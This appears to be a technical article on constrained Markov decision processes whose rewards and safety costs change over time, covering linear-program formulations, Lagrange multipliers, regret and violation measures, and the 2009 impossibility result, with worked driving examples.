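# Constrained Markov decision processes with changing rewards and safety costs

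## The constrained decision problem and what a change does to it

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of sequential decisions under uncertainty. At each step, an agent observes the current state, chooses an action, receives a reward and moves to a next state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. Operations researchers developed the model in the 1950s, and it is now the standard way to describe a task in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) also assigns a cost to every action, and the agent must maximize its reward while keeping the expected total cost under a set limit.

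A CMDP suits tasks where someone can set a limit on the cost but can't say how much reward a unit of cost is worth. Zadorojniy and Shwartz (2005), in *Robustness of policies in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of a telecommunication network, where transmitting at full power gives the shortest delay but uses the most energy. Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Non-stationary Rewards and Constraints*, mention vehicles that must not crash and bidding agents that must not exhaust an advertising budget. An engineer could instead subtract some multiple of the cost from the reward and solve an ordinary MDP, but to choose the multiple for the network, she would have to know beforehand how much delay a unit of power is worth. Solving a CMDP determines this multiple, so it changes when the task changes.

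The rewards and safety costs of a task can change over time. Ding and Lavaei (2023), in *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints*, give traffic and electricity demand as examples, and warn that a system that fails to adapt can quickly break its safety limit. The classical theory assumes that rewards and costs are fixed, but we start with it because it already contains most of the tools for working out what a change will do.

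### From policies to a linear program

An episode is one run of the task from start to end, and it has H steps. A policy π gives, for each step and each state s, the probability π(a|s) of every action a. The return R(π) is the total reward that the agent expects from one episode under π. The cost C(π) is the expected total cost, and α is the threshold. Eitan Altman set the model out in a book of 1999, and Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, use his formulation for an agent that learns over repeated episodes. With a single cost, the problem is:

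maximise R(π) over all policies π, subject to C(π) ≤ α.

A CMDP may have several costs, each with its own threshold. Some papers, including Ding and Lavaei's, set a lower bound on a "utility" instead of an upper bound on a cost, which is equivalent after a change of sign. Both versions bound an expectation, so a policy can satisfy the constraint and still occasionally produce a high-cost run.

The usual way to solve an ordinary MDP is to work backwards from the last step. This relies on Bellman's principle, which says that whatever has happened so far, the rest of an optimal policy is optimal for the rest of the task. The principle can fail when expected cost is limited. Suppose a trip leads with probability 1/2 onto an empty road, where the cost is always 0, and with probability 1/2 into a town, where driving fast has a cost of 1 and driving slowly has a cost of 0. If the expected cost of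 the whole trip may be at most 0.3, the vehicle may drive fast in town 60% of the time, because half of 0.6 is 0.3. A calculation that started in the town with the same threshold would allow only 30%. The optimal behaviour in town therefore depends on the chance that the vehicle would have taken the empty road instead. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) shows that the only optimal policy of a CMDP can violate Bellman's principle, and adds that limits on the cost along each realised path do not cause this problem.

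The way out is to choose frequencies instead of actions. The occupancy measure qₕ(s,a) is the probability that the agent is in state s and takes action a at step h. Return and cost are both weighted sums of these probabilities, so the CMDP turns into a linear program:

maximise Σ qₕ(s,a) rₕ(s,a)

subject to Σ qₕ(s,a) cₕ(s,a) ≤ α,

Σₐ q₁(s,a) = μ(s) for every state s,

Σₐ qₕ(s,a) = Σ Pₕ₋₁(s | s′,a′) qₕ₋₁(s′,a′) for every state s and every step h ≥ 2,

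and qₕ(s,a) ≥ 0 throughout.

Here μ is the distribution of starting states, P holds the transition probabilities, and the sum on the right of the fourth line runs over all earlier pairs (s′,a′). The third and fourth lines require the probability of being in a state to equal the probability of having arrived there. Any q that satisfies these constraints belongs to some policy, given by π(a|s) = q(s,a) / Σ_b q(s,b). In the trip above, the pair (town, fast) has occupancy 0.3 and the town as a whole has 0.5, so the formula gives 0.3/0.5, which is the original 60% probability of choosing fast in town.

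The linear program also explains why the best policy is usually randomised. It has an optimum at a corner of the feasible set, where the number of non-zero entries is at most the number of constraint rows. The bookkeeping rows account for one action per state and step, and the cost row allows one more, so the policy can randomise between two actions at one state and step. Zadorojniy and Shwartz restate Altman's general theorem that, with K constraints, some optimal policy randomises at most K times. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves a version for long-run averages. For a single constraint, it also finds an alternative without randomisation, in which the agent alternates between fixed policies in a round-robin.

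Ding and Lavaei, citing Altman, note that the best deterministic policy, which does not randomise, can lose as much as the whole gap between the best and the worst policy. They conclude that Q-learning and similar methods, which look for one best action in each state, may be unsuitable here.

### Fast, slow and the price of cost

In a smaller example, each episode is a single choice between driving fast, with reward 1 and cost 1, and driving slowly, with reward 0.4 and cost 0. The threshold on expected cost is 0.3. If the agent drives fast with probability p, its expected return is 0.4 + 0.6p and its expected cost is p. Return increases with p, so the best safe policy sets p = 0.3, for an expected return of 0.58. The best safe deterministic policy is to always drive slowly, for a return of 0.4.

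The Lagrangian folds the two accounts into one:

L(π,λ) = R(π) − λ (C(π) − α), with λ ≥ 0.

The multiplier λ is the penalty for each unit of cost, so fast is worth 1 − λ and slow is worth 0.4. When λ is below 0.6, fast is better and the largest attainable value of L is 1 − 0.7λ. Above 0.6, slow is better and the largest value is 0.4 + 0.3λ. This largest value is lowest at λ = 0.6, where it equals 0.58, the return of the best constrained policy. This equality is called strong duality. Altman proves in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* that, under suitable conditions, the linear program and its dual have the same optimal value. The multiplier at this minimum also gives how fast the best return changes with small shifts in the threshold. Tightening the threshold from 0.3 to 0.2 lowers the best return by 0.6 × 0.1, to 0.52.

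What makes the Lagrangian attractive in practice is that a fixed λ leaves an ordinary MDP with reward r − λc, and there the backward calculation works again. A primal-dual method takes advantage of this. It improves the policy at the current multiplier, observes the cost and then updates

λ ← max(0, λ + η (C(π) − α)),

where η is a step size. Too much cost raises the price and too little lowers it. But the example shows a weakness. At λ = 0.6 every policy ties, and at any other price the best response is all fast or all slow. Nothing in the Lagrangian singles out the 30% mixture, and an agent that always plays the best response will swing from one extreme to the other around it.

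How high can the price go? That depends on the Slater margin γ, the distance between the threshold and the lowest cost that any policy can reach; when it is positive, the problem satisfies Slater's condition. In the example slow costs nothing, so γ = 0.3. The margin caps the multiplier by a short argument. At the optimal price no policy has a larger Lagrangian than the optimal return, and this includes the safest policy π̄, whose Lagrangian is R(π̄) + λγ. Rearranging gives

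λ ≤ (best return − R(π̄)) / γ.

For the example this is (0.58 − 0.4)/0.3 = 0.6, so the cap is exact. Efroni and colleagues use the same ratio in their bounds. Ding and Lavaei use a looser cap, H/γ, which holds because total rewards over H steps, with each reward between 0 and 1, differ by at most H. If slow had a cost of exactly 0.3, the margin would be zero, any Lagrange multiplier from about 0.86 upwards would be optimal, and no cap would exist. If slow had a cost above 0.3, no policy would be safe, and a primal-dual method would keep raising its multiplier forever.

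### One change at a time

If the reward of slow falls from 0.4 to 0.1 and nothing else changes, the best policy is still the 30% mixture, because it already used fast as often as the limit allows. Its return is now 0.37. The multiplier at which fast and slow tie rises to λ = 0.9, since 1 − λ = 0.1.

If the reward returns to its original value and the cost of slow rises from 0 to 0.2, the cost of a policy becomes 0.2 + 0.8p, which reaches the threshold at p = 0.125. The best return is then 0.475. The two actions tie when 1 − λ = 0.4 − 0.2λ, so λ = 0.75.

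| Situation | Best share of fast | Best return | Multiplier | Slater margin | Return of the old policy | Cost of the old policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original task | 30% | 0.58 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| Slow earns 0.1 | 30% | 0.37 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Slow costs 0.2 | 12.5% | 0.475 | 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.58 | 0.44 |

An agent that keeps its old policy after the cost change still earns 0.58, but it exceeds the threshold by 0.14 in every episode. Judged by return alone, it would rank above an agent that adapted correctly and dropped to 0.475. After the reward change, the return falls by more than a third even though the agent has done nothing wrong. The return curve is therefore a poor guide to whether an agent has coped with either change.

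A change in the reward alone can cause violations in an agent that carries over a Lagrange multiplier instead of a policy, because the old multiplier may no longer be right. Take a primal-dual agent that has settled at λ = 0.6 and always plays the best response to its current multiplier. After the reward change, fast is worth 0.4 to it and slow 0.1, so it drives fast every time and exceeds the threshold by 0.7 per episode until λ has passed 0.9. With a step size of 0.05, this takes nine episodes. The cost change takes five, because the new multiplier is closer to the old one. The reward change therefore does more harm, even though it leaves the best policy unchanged. Real algorithms change their policies gradually and so violate the constraint less, but the mechanism is the same.

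The cost change also shrank the Slater margin γ from 0.3 to 0.1, while the multiplier rose only modestly, from 0.6 to 0.75. The smaller margin raises Ding and Lavaei's cap H/γ from 3.3 to 10. In the version of their result that relies on the margin, the bounds on lost return and on violations both contain a factor 1/γ, so a small rise in the cost of the safest action can weaken the guarantee threefold with little visible effect on the optimum.

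Ding and Lavaei let rewards, utilities, thresholds and transition probabilities vary by episode. Each enters the linear program at a different place. A new reward changes only the objective, so every policy keeps its old cost and safe policies remain safe. A new cost changes the cost row and can make safe policies unsafe. A new threshold changes the right-hand side of that row. Zadorojniy and Shwartz prove that any policy using only actions the old optimum used is optimal when the threshold equals its own cost, so a slightly different threshold may require only a new mixing probability. With a threshold of 0.2, the driver plays fast 20% of the time, and the multiplier stays at 0.6.

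A change in the transitions is the least visible of the four. If the chance of ending up in town rises from 1/2 to 3/4 in the trip example, the old policy of driving fast in 60% of town visits has a safety cost of 0.45, even though no reward, cost or threshold has changed. To stay within the threshold, the policy can now drive fast in only 40% of town visits. A shift in where episodes begin has a similar effect. *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) treats this shift as a perturbation of the right-hand side of the bookkeeping rows, and shows that the optimal occupancies and multipliers move by at most a problem-dependent constant times the size of the shift.

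A small change in the problem can change the best policy a lot. If driving slowly earns 0.99, the best policy is still to drive fast 30% of the time. If it earns 1.01, the best policy is never to drive fast, although the best return rises only from 0.993 to 1.01. Zadorojniy and Shwartz warn that optimal policies do not in general vary continuously with the problem's data. Altman and Gaitsgory (1993), in *Stability and singular perturbations in constrained Markov decision problems*, establish conditions under which the optimal value and policy are stable when immediate costs and transition probabilities change, and they study singular cases in which both jump.

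Ding and Lavaei measure change in the problem by adding up the changes between consecutive episodes (a variation budget), while Stradi and colleagues add up each episode's distance from one fixed reference (corruption). Ding and Lavaei also separately measure how far the optimal policy moves, because neither a change in the problem nor a change in the optimal policy implies the other.

### Four measures of performance

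In each episode t = 1 to T, the agent plays policy πₜ. Rₜ(π) and Cₜ(π) are the return and cost of a policy π in episode t, and αₜ is the threshold. The running example is ten episodes of the driving task. Slow has a cost of 0 in the first five episodes and 0.2 in the last five, and an agent that hasn't detected the change plays fast 30% of the time throughout.

Regret is return lost against some comparator, and the choice of comparator matters a great deal. Static regret uses the best single policy in hindsight:

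static regret = Σₜ Rₜ(π̂) − Σₜ Rₜ(πₜ),

where π̂ has the highest total return among all fixed policies that are safe on average over the T episodes. This is the definition of Stradi and colleagues. In the ten episodes slow costs 0.1 on average, so π̂ plays fast 22.2% of the time and earns 5.333. The unchanged agent earns 5.8, and its static regret is −0.467.

Dynamic regret uses a fresh comparator for each episode:

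dynamic regret = Σₜ (OPTₜ − Rₜ(πₜ)),

where OPTₜ is the best return that a safe policy can earn in episode t. The comparators earn 5 × 0.58 + 5 × 0.475 = 5.275 in all. The unchanged agent's dynamic regret is −0.525.

Both numbers are negative, which could not happen in an ordinary MDP with a comparator for each episode. The agent outperforms the comparators here because it violates a constraint that they satisfy. Efroni and colleagues note this, and for some of their algorithms they bound a stricter regret that sums only the shortfalls, so that extra reward from an unsafe episode cannot offset a shortfall in another.

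Net violation lets safe episodes offset unsafe ones:

net violation = Σₜ (Cₜ(πₜ) − αₜ).

The unchanged agent scores 5 × 0 + 5 × 0.14 = 0.7. An agent that drove slowly in the first five episodes and then switched to 30% would score −1.5 + 0.7 = −0.8.

Positive violation cancels nothing:

positive violation = Σₜ max(0, Cₜ(πₜ) − αₜ).

Both agents score 0.7, for they exceed the threshold by the same amount in the same five episodes.

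| Share of fast, episodes 1–5 and 6–10 | Return | Static regret | Dynamic regret | Net violation | Positive violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30%, then 30% | 5.800 | −0.467 | −0.525 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| 0%, then 30% | 4.900 | 0.433 | 0.375 | −0.800 | 0.700 |
| 22.2% throughout | 5.333 | 0 | −0.058 | 0 | 0.389 |
| 30%, then 12.5% | 5.275 | 0.058 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The comparator π̂, in the third row, stays under the threshold in the first half but exceeds it by 0.078 per episode in the second. The agent in the last row makes the best safe choice in every episode and still has positive static regret. This could not happen without constraints, because a comparator that may change its policy every episode would earn at least as much as one that may not. Here, the changing comparator must be safe in every episode, while π̂ must be safe only on average. Stradi and colleagues point out that a policy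 that is safe only on average can do arbitrarily better than one that is safe every time, and they conclude that their regret and dynamic regret are not comparable. Their comparator is also the one used in the 2009 impossibility result, which shows that no algorithm can always keep both lost reward and violations small.

In this literature, a bound is "small" if it is sublinear, meaning that it grows more slowly than the number of episodes T, so the average per episode goes to zero. The typical rate is √T, which gives a total of order 100 after 10,000 episodes, or 0.01 per episode.

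Whether to bound net or positive violation depends on the application. Ding and Lavaei argue for the net sum (counted as zero when it is negative) in supply chains and energy systems, where supply and demand only need to balance in the long run. They add that an agent facing unknown, changing constraints may be unable to satisfy them every time. Stradi and colleagues want to bound the positive sum, because avoiding a collision today does not undo an earlier crash. Their argument seems better where safety is at stake.

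The difference between net and positive violation matters for algorithms even when nothing changes. If the primal-dual agent that swings between extremes drives fast in three episodes of every ten and slowly in seven, its average return is 0.58 and its net violation is 3 × 0.7 − 7 × 0.3 = 0, but its positive violation is 2.1. Efroni and colleagues found the same difference in their theoretical analysis of four learning algorithms for a fixed but unknown CMDP. The two that solve a linear program in every episode achieve √T bounds on the sums of positive parts. The two Lagrangian algorithms achieve √T bounds only on sums in which positive and negative terms can cancel, and the paper leaves open whether a Lagrangian method can do better. However, the linear programs require a lot of computation. The larger one has on the order of S²AH variables for S states, A actions and H steps, which is a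 million for 100 states, 10 actions and 10 steps.

Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023), in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, partly answer the question. They replace the linear penalty on cost with a quadratic one, the augmented Lagrangian. This removes the tie, so at λ = 0.6 in the driving task the new objective has a single peak, at 30% fast. Their algorithm achieves √T for both regret and violation without cancellation. They also point out that such a bound limits how many episodes can exceed the threshold by a given amount. If the total positive violation after 10,000 episodes is at most 100, then at most 1,000 episodes can have exceeded the threshold by 0.1 or more. A bound on the net sum does not limit the number of such episodes.

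Even positive violation needs some caution, because it uses each policy's expected cost rather than the cost actually incurred. A driver who chooses the fast option with 30% probability before every trip has a positive violation of zero, while one who takes three fast trips in ten on a fixed schedule has a positive violation of 2.1 over those ten trips, though an observer would see the same proportion of fast trips. The distinction is minor when each episode has one choice but substantial in long episodes, where a mixed policy spreads its fast stretches evenly and an oscillating agent puts a hundred of them into one run.

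The algorithm of Müller and colleagues also needs a policy known to be strictly safe, with a known margin γ. Before exploring, it repeats this policy for a number of episodes that grows roughly as 1/γ². In the driving task the policy is *slow*, and its margin is 0.3. After the cost change the margin is 0.1, so the same preparation would take about nine times as long. If the cost of *slow* rose to 0.35, the supposedly safe policy would violate the constraint.

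## 2009: lost reward and violations cannot always both be kept small

Static regret compares an agent with the best single policy that is safe on average over all T episodes. Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu (2009) proved in *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints* that when costs can change arbitrarily, no algorithm can guarantee both sublinear static regret and sublinear net violation. Mannor and Tsitsiklis had announced the result at a conference in 2006, in *Online Learning with Constraints*. Their setting has one decision per episode and no states or transitions. A CMDP with a single state is such a problem, so the result applies even to the simplest CMDPs, as Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints*.

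### A game against Nature

In each episode of a repeated game, the agent chooses a row of a table and an opponent called Nature simultaneously chooses a column. The row and column determine the expected reward and cost. The agent may know the whole table, but it doesn't know which columns Nature will choose, and Nature may respond to the agent's earlier moves. The agent must keep its long-run average cost at or below the threshold, whatever Nature does.

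Mannor and colleagues' comparator, the reward-in-hindsight, is the highest average reward that a fixed mixture of rows could have earned while meeting the threshold on average, given how often Nature chose each column. The order of the columns doesn't change this value, but it matters a great deal for the agent, which has to act before it knows what comes next.

Their counterexample has a threshold of 0:

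| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | reward 1, cost −1 | reward 1, cost 1 |
| Row 2 | reward 0, cost −1 | reward −1, cost −1 |

Row 1 always has the higher reward, and its cost exceeds the threshold only in column 2. If Nature has chosen column 2 in at most half of the episodes, an agent that always played row 1 would have met the threshold, so the reward-in-hindsight is 1.

Nature can exploit this by playing column 2 until row 1 makes up at most three quarters of the agent's choices so far. It then plays column 1 for as many episodes as the column 2 phase lasted, and starts again. If the agent keeps row 1 above three quarters forever, nature never leaves column 2, and the agent's average cost stays above 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2. Otherwise, the agent has played row 2 in at least a quarter of the episodes before the switch to column 1. The episodes before the switch make up at least half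 of the history when the column 1 phase ends, so row 2 still accounts for at least an eighth of the agent's choices. The two columns are then equally frequent, so the comparator earns 1 per episode and the agent at most 7/8. Nature can repeat this cycle forever, so the average regret keeps returning to at least 1/8.

### Two tasks with the same first half

A simpler illustration, which is not the construction of the 2009 paper, shows the same conflict. The threshold is 0.5. Action A always has a reward of 1, and action B always has a reward of 0 and a cost of 0.5. In the first half of the T episodes, A has a cost of 1. In the second half its cost depends on the task:

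| | Cost of A, first half | Cost of A, second half | Best fixed policy, safe on average | Best fixed policy, safe in every episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 1 | 0 | always A, return T | always B, return 0 |
| Task 2 | 1 | 1 | always B, return 0 | always B, return 0 |

The two tasks are identical in the first half, so the agent uses A for the same expected share x of those episodes in both. In task 1, it earns xT/2 in the first half and at most T/2 in the second, so its static regret is at least (1 − x)T/2. In task 2, each use of A exceeds the threshold by 0.5 and using B never offsets the excess, so the violation is at least xT/4. Changing x to lower one bound raises the other. Both bounds equal T/6 when x = 2/3. For 10,000 episodes, T/6 is about 1,667, while √T is 100.

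*Lazy Lagrangians with Predictions for Online Learning* (Anderson, Iosifidis and Leith, 2022) proves that the impossibility remains even if the agent sees each episode's rewards and costs before it acts. In the illustration, the agent can know that A has a cost of 1 today without knowing whether A will have a cost of 0 later.

The illustration is cruder than the original game because B's cost equals the threshold, so the Slater margin is zero and the agent can never offset excess cost in task 2. In the original game, row 2 has a margin of 1, so an episode of row 2 can offset an episode of row 1. A small margin in the illustration would not let the agent keep both regret and violations small. If B had a cost of 0.4, the agent could offset the excess cost of playing A in only one third of the first half, and its regret in task 1 would still be at least T/3. But if B had a cost of 0, the agent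 could play A throughout the first half, see which task it was in, and then offset all the excess cost if necessary. The same plan would work in the original game if Nature switched columns at a known halfway point, so Nature instead waits until the agent has played row 2 often enough.

### Overspending early and repaying later

The comparator in task 1 exceeds the threshold for T/2 episodes and compensates by staying below it in the other T/2. An agent can copy this only by betting that A's safety cost will fall, and in task 2 the cost does not fall.

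Now suppose that the comparator must meet the threshold in every episode. A fixed policy then cannot use A in either task, because A's cost is too high in the first half. The comparator always plays B, and an agent that does the same has zero regret and zero violation in both tasks. An agent that knows when the second half begins can even match a comparator that changes its policy between episodes. It plays B in the first half, then tries A once. If A has zero cost, the agent keeps playing A and has lost nothing. Otherwise it returns to B with a total violation of 0.5.

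Sun, Dey and Kapoor (2016), in *Risk-Aware Algorithms for Adversarial Contextual Bandits*, draw the same distinction for online convex problems, in which the agent chooses a point from a convex set and then observes a convex loss and a convex constraint. They adapt the 2009 game to show that any agent that meets the constraint in the long run can have linear regret against the best decision that is safe on average. Assuming that some fixed decision is safe in every episode, they give an algorithm whose regret against the best such decision grows at most as √T and whose net violation grows at most as T^(3/4).

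Given perfect forecasts of the next episode, the algorithm of Anderson and colleagues can keep regret below a constant and violations to order √T against the weaker comparator, a fixed decision that is safe in every episode. Even with these forecasts, the impossibility result still holds against a decision that is safe only on average.

Low regret is also less informative when the comparator is weaker. An agent that always plays B in task 1 has no regret against the best fixed policy that is safe in every episode. However, it earns no reward, even though A had no safety cost half the time.

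The choice of comparator, like the choice between net and positive violation, depends on whether later savings can make up for an early excess. An advertiser with a yearly budget can offset early overspending by spending less later, so the theorem is a real obstacle in that case. Avoiding collisions later does not undo an earlier one, so a comparator that is safe only on average is hard to defend there. Stradi, Kalupahana and colleagues (2026) note in *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* that the best fixed strategy in hindsight may violate the constraints in many rounds. In task 1 its positive violation is T/4, so even an agent that knew the whole future could not match its return and keep positive violation sublinear. The theorem is therefore less discouraging for safety limits than it first appears, because its comparator would be unacceptable in many safety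 applications.

### How much the agent can still guarantee

Mannor and colleagues also worked out what an agent can achieve against an arbitrary opponent. In their game, let q be the share of episodes in which Nature chose column 2. The reward-in-hindsight is 1 up to q = 1/2, then falls along the curve 1/2 + 1/(2q) − q to 0 at q = 1. The agent can attain the convex hull of this function, the highest convex curve that never rises above it. Here the hull is the straight line 1 − q, so at q = 1/2 the agent can guarantee an average reward of 1/2 rather than the reward-in-hindsight of 1.

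The agent can reach the line by forecasting Nature's next column and playing the mixture that would earn the most while staying safe if the forecast were right. Against column 1, this is row 1, with a reward of 1. Against column 2, it is an even mixture of the two rows, with an average reward of 0 and an average cost of 0. The forecasts must be calibrated, so that when the agent gives column 2 a probability of 30%, column 2 appears in about 30% of those episodes. In this game, a comparator that made the best safe choice separately in each episode would also earn 1 − q.

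With a single constraint, no continuous target above the convex hull is attainable. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) extends this limit to discontinuous targets, wherever the frequencies of Nature's choices are rational. Mannor and colleagues left open whether the hull is also the best possible target with two or more constraints.

Lost reward and violations can conflict only when costs depend on the agent's actions and also change over time. If costs depend only on the agent's action, the reward-in-hindsight is convex, so the agent can attain it however the rewards change. The agent can also attain it if costs depend only on Nature's choice and the threshold can be met at all, because its actions then have no effect on the constraint.

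The theorem also does not imply that every changing task is this hard. Mannor and colleagues tested two simpler algorithms, which lack the full guarantee, on a 90-minute record of a computer's activity with more than 500,000 interrupts. The agent decided when to put the processor to sleep. It earned a reward for saving power and incurred a cost when an interrupt arrived during sleep. One algorithm multiplied the cost by a factor that it doubled when the average cost was above the threshold and halved otherwise. The other forecast interrupts from past ones, giving recent data more weight, and earned a higher reward at the same average cost.

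### Three ways around the theorem

Later authors have restricted how much the costs change, weakened the comparator, or accepted only a share of the comparator's reward.

Stradi and colleagues took the first route in 2024. Their bounds on static regret and positive violation grow as √T + C, up to logarithmic factors, where C is the corruption. These bounds are compatible with the theorem because C can grow in proportion to T, as it does in task 1. There, A has a cost of 1 in half of the episodes and 0 in the other half, so the distances from any fixed reference add up to at least T/2.

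The variation budget of task 1 is only 1, because the cost of A changes once, by 1. A small variation budget is therefore not enough to avoid the theorem's conclusion. Ding and Lavaei's guarantees depend on a variation budget, but they also use a comparator that is safe in every episode.

Some comparators fall between meeting the budget in every episode (a window of one) and meeting it only on average over all T episodes (a window of T). *Cautious regret minimization* (Liakopoulos, Destounis and colleagues, 2019) introduced a "K-benchmark", which must meet the budget over windows of K episodes. *Online Continuous DR-Submodular Maximization with Long-Term Budget Constraints* (Sadeghi and Fazel, 2019) uses windows of length W and obtains sublinear regret and violation when W grows more slowly than T. Because its rewards need not be concave, it compares the agent with only 1 − 1/e, or about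 63%, of the comparator's reward. In task 1, always playing A exceeds the budget for every window length shorter than T, since a window that starts with the first episode contains more costly episodes than free ones.

Castiglioni, Celli and colleagues (2022), in *A Unifying Framework for Online Optimization with Long-Term Constraints*, kept the comparator that is safe on average and gave the first guarantees against it for costs that an adversary chooses. Under these guarantees, the agent earns a share of the comparator's reward. To see where the share comes from, suppose no action exceeds the threshold by more than 1 and some safe strategy stays below it by at least ρ in every episode. An agent could follow the comparator with probability ρ/(1 + ρ) and the safe strategy otherwise. The comparator adds at most ρ/(1 + ρ) to the expected excess, and the safe strategy subtracts at least ρ × 1/(1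 + ρ), which is the same amount. The mixture is therefore safe in every episode and, if rewards are never negative, earns at least a share ρ/(1 + ρ) of the comparator's reward. This share is 23% for ρ = 0.3 and 9% for ρ = 0.1.

Bernasconi, Castiglioni and Celli (2024), in *No-Regret is not enough! Bandits with General Constraints through Adaptive Regret Minimization*, prove that no algorithm with sublinear violations can guarantee a larger share. Their proof also uses two tasks with the same first half, in which the tempting action has a high safety cost and the safe action has a margin of ρ. In one task, the tempting action stops earning reward in the second half, so an agent that was cautious early cannot make up the reward it missed. In the other, the safe action loses almost all of its margin, so an agent that exceeded the cost limit early cannot offset the excess.

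In a CMDP, the excess can build up over the H steps of an episode, so *Best-of-Both-Worlds Policy Optimization for CMDPs with Bandit Feedback* (2024) guarantees a smaller share, of order ρ/(ρ + H). With a margin of ρ = 1 and H = 10 steps, this ratio is 1/11. If the margin is zero, as it is for action B, the guaranteed share is also zero.

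## From 2020: changing rewards under a fixed safety rule

The impossibility result of 2009 depends on costs that change without warning. If each episode's costs are instead drawn independently from one unknown distribution, individual costs still vary, but a policy has the same expected cost in every episode. A fixed policy that is safe on average across episodes is therefore safe in expectation in each one. This removes the conflict between regret and violations, even if rewards change arbitrarily.

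*Online Convex Optimization with Stochastic Constraints* (Yu, Neely and Wei, 2017) adopted this assumption in response to the 2009 result. It proved that, for problems without states, expected regret and net violation both grow no faster than √T. *Online Learning in Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (Wei, Yu and Neely, 2017) reached the same rate for several MDPs that run in parallel under shared constraints, but the agent had to know the transition probabilities. *Upper Confidence Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning for CMDP with Adversarial Loss* (Qiu, Wei and colleagues, 2020) removed that requirement.

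### The algorithm of 2020, step by step

In the setting of Qiu and colleagues, transition probabilities are fixed but unknown, rewards change arbitrarily, and costs come from a fixed distribution. The agent gets full feedback, which means that after each episode it sees that episode's entire reward and cost functions, including the entries for states it never visited and actions it never took. With bandit feedback, it would see only the rewards and costs along its own path. An electricity trader gets roughly full feedback, because the market publishes prices whether or not she trades. A robot that discovers the cost of a collision only by colliding gets bandit feedback.

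Full feedback does not extend to the transitions, which the agent has to learn from its own path. It counts how often it has taken each action in each state, and where it ended up. With probability at least 1 − ζ, the true transition probabilities for a state and action differ from the observed frequencies, summed over next states, by at most

√(2S′ log((T+1)SA/ζ) / N),

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions, S′ is the number of possible next states, and N is the number of visits. All transition models within this distance form the confidence set. Four times as many visits halve the distance. The agent recomputes the set only when the visits to some state-action pair have doubled, because a new set can make the policy jump, and such jumps add to the violation bound.

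Next, the agent chooses a policy. It searches over all occupancy measures q that are possible under some model in the confidence set, and maximises

Rₜ₋₁(q) − λ Cₜ₋₁(q) − √T · D(q, q̃ₜ₋₁).

The first two terms are last episode's return minus the cost weighted by its multiplier, as in the Lagrangian. D is the relative entropy, which measures how far q is from the previous choice. The tilde means that the agent mixes a uniform choice, with weight 1/T, into the previous one so that no probability gets stuck near zero. Because the agent may also pick the transition model, it plans for the most favourable model that its data allow. If that model is wrong, data from the resulting visits help to rule it out.

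The entropy term prevents the swings between all fast and all slow that a best-responding agent makes. In the driving task, which has no transitions to learn, the update multiplies the odds of driving fast by exp((0.6 − λ)/√T), apart from the small mixing step. With T = 10,000 episodes and λ at zero, the odds rise by 0.6% per episode.

The agent then updates the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + η (Cₜ₋₁(qₜ) − α)), with η = 1/(H√T).

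For one-step episodes and T = 10,000, η is 0.01. Qiu and colleagues actually track λ/η, which Yu and colleagues call a virtual queue. Excess cost lengthens the queue, and unused allowance shortens it. *A Low Complexity Algorithm* (short title) had earlier compared this quantity to a backlog of violations.

With high probability, both static regret and net violation are at most of order HS√(AT), up to logarithmic factors. No algorithm can guarantee regret below order √(HSAT), so the regret bound is within a factor of about √(HS) of the best possible. The bound becomes informative only after many episodes. In a task with 10 steps, 100 states, 10 actions and a maximum return of 10 per episode, HS√(AT) comes to 3.2 per episode after a million episodes and 0.32 after 100 million, before constants and logarithms.

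The theorem also assumes that some constant bounds the optimal multipliers of every CMDP formed by averaging the rewards over √T consecutive episodes. Qiu and colleagues describe this assumption as weaker than Slater's condition.

### Why a new reward leads to violations

As long as λ stays above zero, each episode adds η(cost − α) to it. Summing over any stretch of episodes gives

rise in λ = η × net violation, or net violation = (rise in λ)/η.

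This total does not depend on how the agent changes its policy. If the update stops λ at zero, λ ends up above the plain sum, so the net violation is at most (rise in λ)/η. The algorithm of Qiu and colleagues applies the update to a planned policy and the previous episode's costs. Their proof therefore adds corrections for errors in the transition model and for how far the policy moves between episodes. Both corrections are of order √T, up to logarithmic factors.

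In the driving task, if the reward of slow falls from 0.4 to 0.1, the optimal multiplier rises from 0.6 to 0.9, while the best policy stays at 30% fast. The multiplier rises only when cost exceeds the threshold, so with η = 0.01 an agent must accumulate 0.3/0.01 = 30 units of net violation to reach the new multiplier. If the cost of slow instead rises from 0 to 0.2, the optimal multiplier rises from 0.6 to 0.75, which requires 15 units. The same formula fits the best-responding agent described earlier, which had a step size of 0.05. Its nine fast trips exceeded the threshold by 6.3 in total and raised λ by 0.05 × 6.3 = 0.315.

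When the reward for driving slowly goes back up to 0.4, the multiplier λ is too high, so the agent drives slowly too often. λ falls back to 0.6 only after the agent has left 30 units of allowed cost unused. Each of these units would have added 0.6 to the return, so the agent loses 18 in total.

| Change, with η = 0.01 | Multiplier | Net violation | Return compared with the best safe policy |
|---|---|---|---|
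| Reward of slow falls from 0.4 to 0.1 | 0.6 to 0.9 | +30 | +27 |
| Cost of slow rises from 0 to 0.2 | 0.6 to 0.75 | +15 | +11.25 |
| Reward of slow rises from 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.9 to 0.6 | −30 | −18 |
| Cost of slow falls from 0.2 to 0 | 0.75 to 0.6 | −15 | −9 |

During the changes that cause violations, the agent earns more than any safe policy could.

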